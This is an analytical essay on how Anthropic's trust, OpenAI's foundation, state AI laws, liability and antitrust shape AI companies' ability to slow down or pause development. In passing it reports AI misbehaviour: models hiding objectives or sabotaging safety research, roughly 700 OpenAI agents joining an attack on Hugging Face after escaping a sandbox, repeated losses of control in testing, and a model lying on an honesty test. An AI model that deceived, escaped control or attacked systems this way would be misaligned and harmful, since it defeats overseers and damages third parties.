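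If the designated director sided with the founders, the trust could try to remove that director. The nominating committee could then call an employee vote, and the company might start selling the model before the votes were counted. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. It is hard to predict which side employees would take, because many of them fear the company's strongest models, but those who own shares would also gain from a profitable release.

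Founders who wanted a delay would have a much easier time. As chief executive, Amodei can hold back a model, as he did when he announced the six-week delay in November. To overrule him, the trust's directors would have to order the launch or dismiss him. Anthropic's structure therefore helps cautious founders resist impatient investors, but it protects the public less well if the founders themselves are impatient.

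Even a clear board majority may be unable to make its decisions stick. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman on November 17, 2023, but employees threatened to leave, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety. Still, any Anthropic director thinking of dismissing a founder knows that the staff there could threaten to leave too.

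### How independent is the trust?

Critics of the trust have complained most about secrecy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, noted that the trust could block important decisions under rules the company had not disclosed. According to loops, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might specify how the trust should choose directors. loops assumed that some large majority of stockholders could dissolve the trust, but the charter contained no procedure for this, so outsiders could not tell how large a majority was needed. Both accounts came out before Anthropic published its prospectus, which explained more of the rules.

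Another complaint is that the trustees know too little about AI safety. The trust's chair, Neil Shah, has a background in global health. The other three trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees can hire experts and request outside reviews, but they need to know enough to recognise when to seek a second opinion on a reassuring answer.

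The founders also helped choose the first trustees, who in turn chose their successors. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", though he thinks the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission.

Anthropic defends the founders' power by describing them in the prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". There is a reasonable case for this, because a trust that nobody could overrule might make serious mistakes that outsiders could not correct. But flexibility also allowed Anthropic to withdraw its pause commitment.

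Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the company's board will split into three groups that serve three-year terms. Public investors would then need several elections to replace the directors they choose, and the trust would still elect the majority of the board. If the trust's share ever passed to someone not committed to the mission, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but these are a weak safeguard because they allow almost any reasonable decision.

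### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could demand conditions on the change because they supervise charities, and OpenAI had begun as one. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so it never had to negotiate such conditions with them.

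OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, according to Stokel-Walker's account of the agreement with California. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured a condition requiring the company's directors to consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters.

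This duty is stricter than Anthropic's. In the example of the delayed model, an OpenAI director could not lawfully cite $3 billion in postponed sales as a reason to release it. A director who wanted the money could still argue that a quick release served the mission, perhaps by giving defenders a better tool or keeping a less careful rival from taking the lead.

OpenAI's structure depends on the independence of the foundation's directors, many of whom also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees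 of Anthropic's trust. He can attend the commercial board's meetings but cannot vote.

The foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. Its 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in November. If a long delay cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose more than $32 billion that it could have spent on charity. Anthropic's trust would lose nothing from a similar fall in Anthropic's value, because its share doesn't entitle it to profits.

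The committee must also be willing to overrule Altman, who normally approves releases. Aprill says it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies do not have to publish much.

### Ordinary public companies

Google, Meta and Microsoft make their safety decisions as ordinary public companies, with no trust or foundation that appoints directors. In 2021 Google ended years of talks with the founders of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, who had asked for a more independent legal structure.

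Founders' voting power still protects some of these companies well from investors. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders hold about half of the votes at Alphabet, because their special shares carry ten votes each. Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's founder share to Zuckerberg's arrangement. But founder control protects restraint only if the founders want restraint, and it did not stop Meta from opening Llama to the US military or Google from dropping its pledge on weapons.

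Microsoft has no controlling founder, yet it cut off services to Israel's Unit 8200 and kept to that decision. A company doesn't need an unusual ownership structure to make a small sacrifice. The structure should matter more when restraint would mean giving up several quarters of growth, and no public AI company has yet faced that choice.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Investors can't easily complain about a risk that a company described before they bought its shares. Anthropic devoted about 30% of its prospectus to risks and warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that Anthropic also said people inside the company share this concern.

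Chakravorti objects that the prospectus covers such harms mainly as costs to Anthropic and its stockholders. He wants the company to publish a second document on how they could affect everyone else. The prospectus also lists Anthropic's public statements about AI's dangers as a risk, because opponents could use them against the company in court.

Anthropic was less willing to commit investors' money to safety. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as confirming that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. If its directors stopped automating AI research for safety reasons, they would be stopping work that Anthropic has told its new stockholders it must do to keep up with rivals.

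Anthropic also told them why someone might want to stop it. Its models increasingly do the company's research, including safety research, and a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors. The models have become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result".

In a statement of November 18, the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

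A stronger trust would not fully answer this criticism, because the founders chose the plan themselves. Their 50.1% lets them overrule investors who are nervous about the race to automate research as easily as investors who oppose a delay out of greed.

Anthropic's usual defence is that less careful companies would build the technology anyway. Its six-week delay is evidence that it is willing to wait, but it still intends to automate its research afterwards.

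### Pressure without votes

Anthropic completed its share sale on November 20. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion after costs, including money from a private sale to business partners. The shares closed that day at $88.91, about 7% above the offer price, so neither the warnings in the prospectus nor the Center for AI Safety's statement had deterred buyers. The price rose again after Anthropic announced its November delay. Investors may therefore tolerate some caution, but they have not yet seen it during a bad quarter.

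In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) also expected the listing to put more pressure on the company's governance. Investors can apply that pressure without outvoting anyone. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares, which could affect how employees vote on the designated director.

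For now, the cash from the sale gives Anthropic some freedom. It exceeds the $70.7 billion in contractual commitments that fall due in the year after September, although the company has many other costs.

Anthropic could find its suppliers harder to resist if that money ran short. Seven companies bought shares in the private sale, and five of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, already provide Anthropic with chips or computing power. Their new shares carry no general vote, but suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used these rights to influence the company. But if a long pause left Anthropic unable to pay, a supplier could demand that it change course in exchange for more time, and neither the trust nor the founders could use their votes to stop it.

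## Can law or agreements between companies remove the penalty for restraint?

A company's ownership structure cannot stop a rival, supplier or government from making restraint expensive. Outside rules can help in two ways. They can make a dangerous choice cost more, and if they bind every company at once, no rival can take the business that a careful company refuses. If *F* is what a company expects to pay in fines and damages for accepting a dangerous use, refusing is more profitable when

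*G* + *P* < *q* × *R* / *r* + *F*

A common rule also reduces *P*, the penalty for refusing, because it is hard to single out a company for obeying the same law as its competitors.

### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

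SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. Each company decides which abilities count as dangerous and what to do about them, so a company with a vague framework has little to comply with.

The fines are also small. Only California's attorney general can sue for them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter, so even a hundred violations would have cost it only about thirteen hours' revenue. A public finding that a company broke its own rules might do more damage than the fine.

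Other governments have followed a similar approach. New York's RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Enforcement will not begin until January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the dates and fines.

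| | Takes effect | Main oversight | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 2027 | New office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Attorney general and independent auditors | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
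| European Union | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's fines come from the AI Act, and developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The fines are large enough to affect a company's decision. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

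### Rewriting the framework first

Under SB 53, a company that finds a safeguard too expensive can remove it from its framework and then comply with the weaker version, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pause commitment in February even if the law had covered that commitment.

SB 53 probably did not cover the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with the law. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published this document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before SB 53, which it had publicly endorsed, took effect. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards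 attached to them. A company has a legal reason to promise less in a document that a state can enforce, so a law like SB 53 can discourage the detailed promises it was meant to strengthen.

Audits alone would not solve this. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because the framework is easy to follow. Gallagher would prefer a system closer to financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Critics of detailed regulation object that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write good technical rules. That is a reason to give the job to outside experts, but nobody has yet set up such a body for AI. In the meantime, legislators could require a waiting period before a weaker framework takes effect, so that a company could not relax a safeguard for a model it was about to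 release.

Even a precise rule leaves room for argument about which models it covers. A week after xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, but a court applying it would have to settle the same kind of dispute.

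### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February it said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with a "High" rating for cyber risk, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that California's justice department would not confirm or deny an investigation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the group's second accusation, made in September, that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control.

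The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a larger gap in California's reporting rules. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, but a state emergency official told legislators at an August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Developers must report a loss of control if it kills or injures someone. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that California therefore cannot know how often models have escaped at companies that did not disclose it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with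 the law.

California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16, under its older unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company gave investigators little beyond published material and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these claims.

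The suit could still affect OpenAI more than SB 53 has. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which would cost much more than a $1 million fine. A nuisance claim can also protect the public at large, including people who have never used ChatGPT, whom a company's concern for its reputation protects poorly.

### Liability and insurance

Liability raises *F* by making a company pay for harm after it happens. The effect depends on what the victim must prove. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court may judge what is reasonable partly by what other companies do, so a careless company may escape liability if the others are careless too. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The state suits alleging that ChatGPT is a defective product could bring some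 of its harms under strict liability, if courts agree that a chatbot is a product.

Neither rule can make a company pay more than it is worth. Courts could partly correct this by awarding extra damages for small accidents that might have been disasters. Suppose one in every 1,000 accidents of a certain kind causes $1 trillion in damage, and the company could pay only $10 billion of that. To charge the company for the other $990 billion in advance, courts would have to add about $990 million to the damages for each small accident. Judges are unlikely to award that much for an accident that hurt nobody.

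AI companies could also share liability for accidents, as American nuclear operators do. Each nuclear operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The law limits their total liability. A similar fund for AI would give OpenAI a financial reason to care whether xAI tests its models properly. But the limit on liability leaves the public with the risk of the worst accidents, and insurers would struggle to set a fair price because there have been so few AI disasters.

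For harm on that scale, it makes more sense to stop a dangerous model beforehand than to demand money afterwards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would do some of both. The bill would create a legal duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws.

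### Government purchasing

A government can reward restraint by buying only from AI companies that pass an independent safety audit. The direct reward would be modest, since even the Pentagon's $200 million contracts are small compared with these companies' revenue. The reward would grow if banks and hospitals adopted the same requirement, because companies that failed the audit could not sell to them either.

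So far the Pentagon has used its purchasing power mainly to remove limits. A company could not refuse a Pentagon demand by citing its duties under California's SB 53, because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

Congress could fix this fairly simply by banning mass analysis of purchased data about Americans. An "all lawful uses" clause permits only what the law permits, so every supplier's contract would then exclude it. Anthropic would no longer have to bargain for the limit, and Hegseth could not punish the company for insisting on it. The limit would also come from elected legislators rather than "unelected tech executives", which would answer his main objection.

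### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, argued that "it would be good for the world to have the option to slow" AI development or pause it temporarily (Quartz, 2026). They were worried about AI that designs its own successors, but they didn't offer to stop alone. According to heise online's *Skynet scenario*, a slowdown would need a worldwide arrangement that bound states and companies, because less cautious developers could otherwise use the time to catch up.

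The July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", had much wider support. Its signers wanted government help to build tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signers Nolan lists include OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with the White House, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

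People signed as individuals, so the statement does not bind their employers. A copy of the list from the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Some of the anonymous signers may have worried about how their employers or colleagues would react.

In September, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the companies to go further than those laws by immediately negotiating a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" and letting third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

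### What antitrust law allows

AI companies that agreed to slow down together might break American competition law. Courts almost automatically rule that deals between rivals to limit what they sell are illegal, because they usually raise prices. An agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to hold back new models for six months could look like such a deal, and customers who sued successfully could collect three times their losses.

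Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous.

Companies have more freedom to share safety research, report attacks to one another or write technical standards, because courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition. They can also lobby together, even for a law that would restrict competition. That may be one reason the July signers addressed Washington instead of proposing a pact.

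The government could also reduce the antitrust risk of a pact. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it plans to challenge an agreement, although this does not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act goes further. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of masks and other medical goods. Hegseth threatened to use the same Act to force Anthropic to drop its limits, but it could also help several companies adopt such limits together.

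### How rivals could check compliance

A large training run is the easiest thing to check because it needs so many chips. One chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and works at 40% of its capacity would take about 2.9 million days to reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so even 30,000 of them would take more than three months. Inspectors could look for that much equipment and electricity use, and cloud providers could report who had rented that many chips.

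It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions. If training methods became three times as efficient, 10,000 chips could also produce a model that once took 30,000 chips the same time to train. And a company could obey a limit on training while its existing models did more and more of its research, which is what worried Clark and Favaro.

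Checking that kind of work requires inspectors inside the company, and the Hugging Face investigation shows how a company can restrict them. OpenAI let in researchers from two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. But Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities weeks earlier, and they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked. Their report was still valuable, since OpenAI could have refused to let them in. Rivals deciding whether to slow down would need inspectors whose access the company could not limit this way.

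### What companies have done since July

Since the July statement, companies have taken the clearest steps alone. OpenAI delayed its largest training run until late August, and Anthropic announced its six-week delay in November. Neither company waited for a rival to do the same, so the delays are better evidence of restraint than a signature. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released more capable models since July, and a company's voluntary delay doesn't assure its rivals that it will delay again.

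### Rivals outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese developers. If Chinese developers were six months behind and kept advancing at the same pace, a three-month pause would halve the American lead and a nine-month pause would reverse it. But they might slow down too, because some developers improve their models by training them on the answers of leading models. Willison reports that Amodei has called for a crackdown on this practice but denies that Anthropic ever wanted to ban models with published weights. Some experts would prefer a deal with China modelled on nuclear arms control, with inspections on both sides.

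Published weights are a harder problem because no agreement can recall them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local, "I think the genie is out of the bottle." He is right about models people have already downloaded, but less so about future models, because a developer would still need a very large data centre to train them.

Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. SB 53 largely avoids this by exempting smaller companies from its main duties. A slowdown agreement couldn't do so as easily, because exempt newcomers could catch up with the leaders and might be less careful. If the agreement covered newcomers too, they might never get the chance to compete. A limit based on what a model can do would be fairer than one based on who built it, provided that someone other than the leaders measured the model's capabilities.

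### Lobbying on both sides

Companies that ask for regulation have often opposed particular bills. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. When Wiener tried again with SB 53, the trade group TechNet opposed the bill unless he amended it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Assembly records show that one version of SB 53 required annual audits, but the final law does not.

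OpenAI has since changed its position. After the Hugging Face attack, its leaders called for a stronger SB 53. According to da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, it also backed the Illinois law, which requires audits, while industry trade groups fought it. OpenAI's support for audits is more credible than a general call for regulation, because audits will cost it money and could reveal embarrassing failures. But its support came after public pressure had grown, and a company can more easily accept a law that also binds its rivals than a promise that binds only itself.

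Industry money also supports both sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Wiener's campaign for Congress, Mission Local reports.

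The largest fight is over whether federal law should replace state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft bill would override state laws for three years. Thirty-six state attorneys general had already opposed a moratorium on such laws, according to Bloomberg Government.

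Companies reasonably argue for one national rule, which would be simpler to follow and would bind competitors in every state. It would help a careful company only if its requirements were at least as strong as the state requirements it replaced. The White House's March 2026 recommendations did not meet that condition, because by Gallagher's account they would have overridden state laws without requiring any safety frameworks or independent checks.

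### The suit to halt frontier development

Rather than wait for legislation, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12. They asked a court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

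A company that paused alone would lose ground to the other four, and a court order against all five would prevent that. But a judge may well decide that Congress should settle a question this large, as the Supreme Court told the engineers, and the order would not apply to developers in China. The plaintiffs are also using executives' warnings as evidence against them, which gives executives a reason to say less about the dangers they see.
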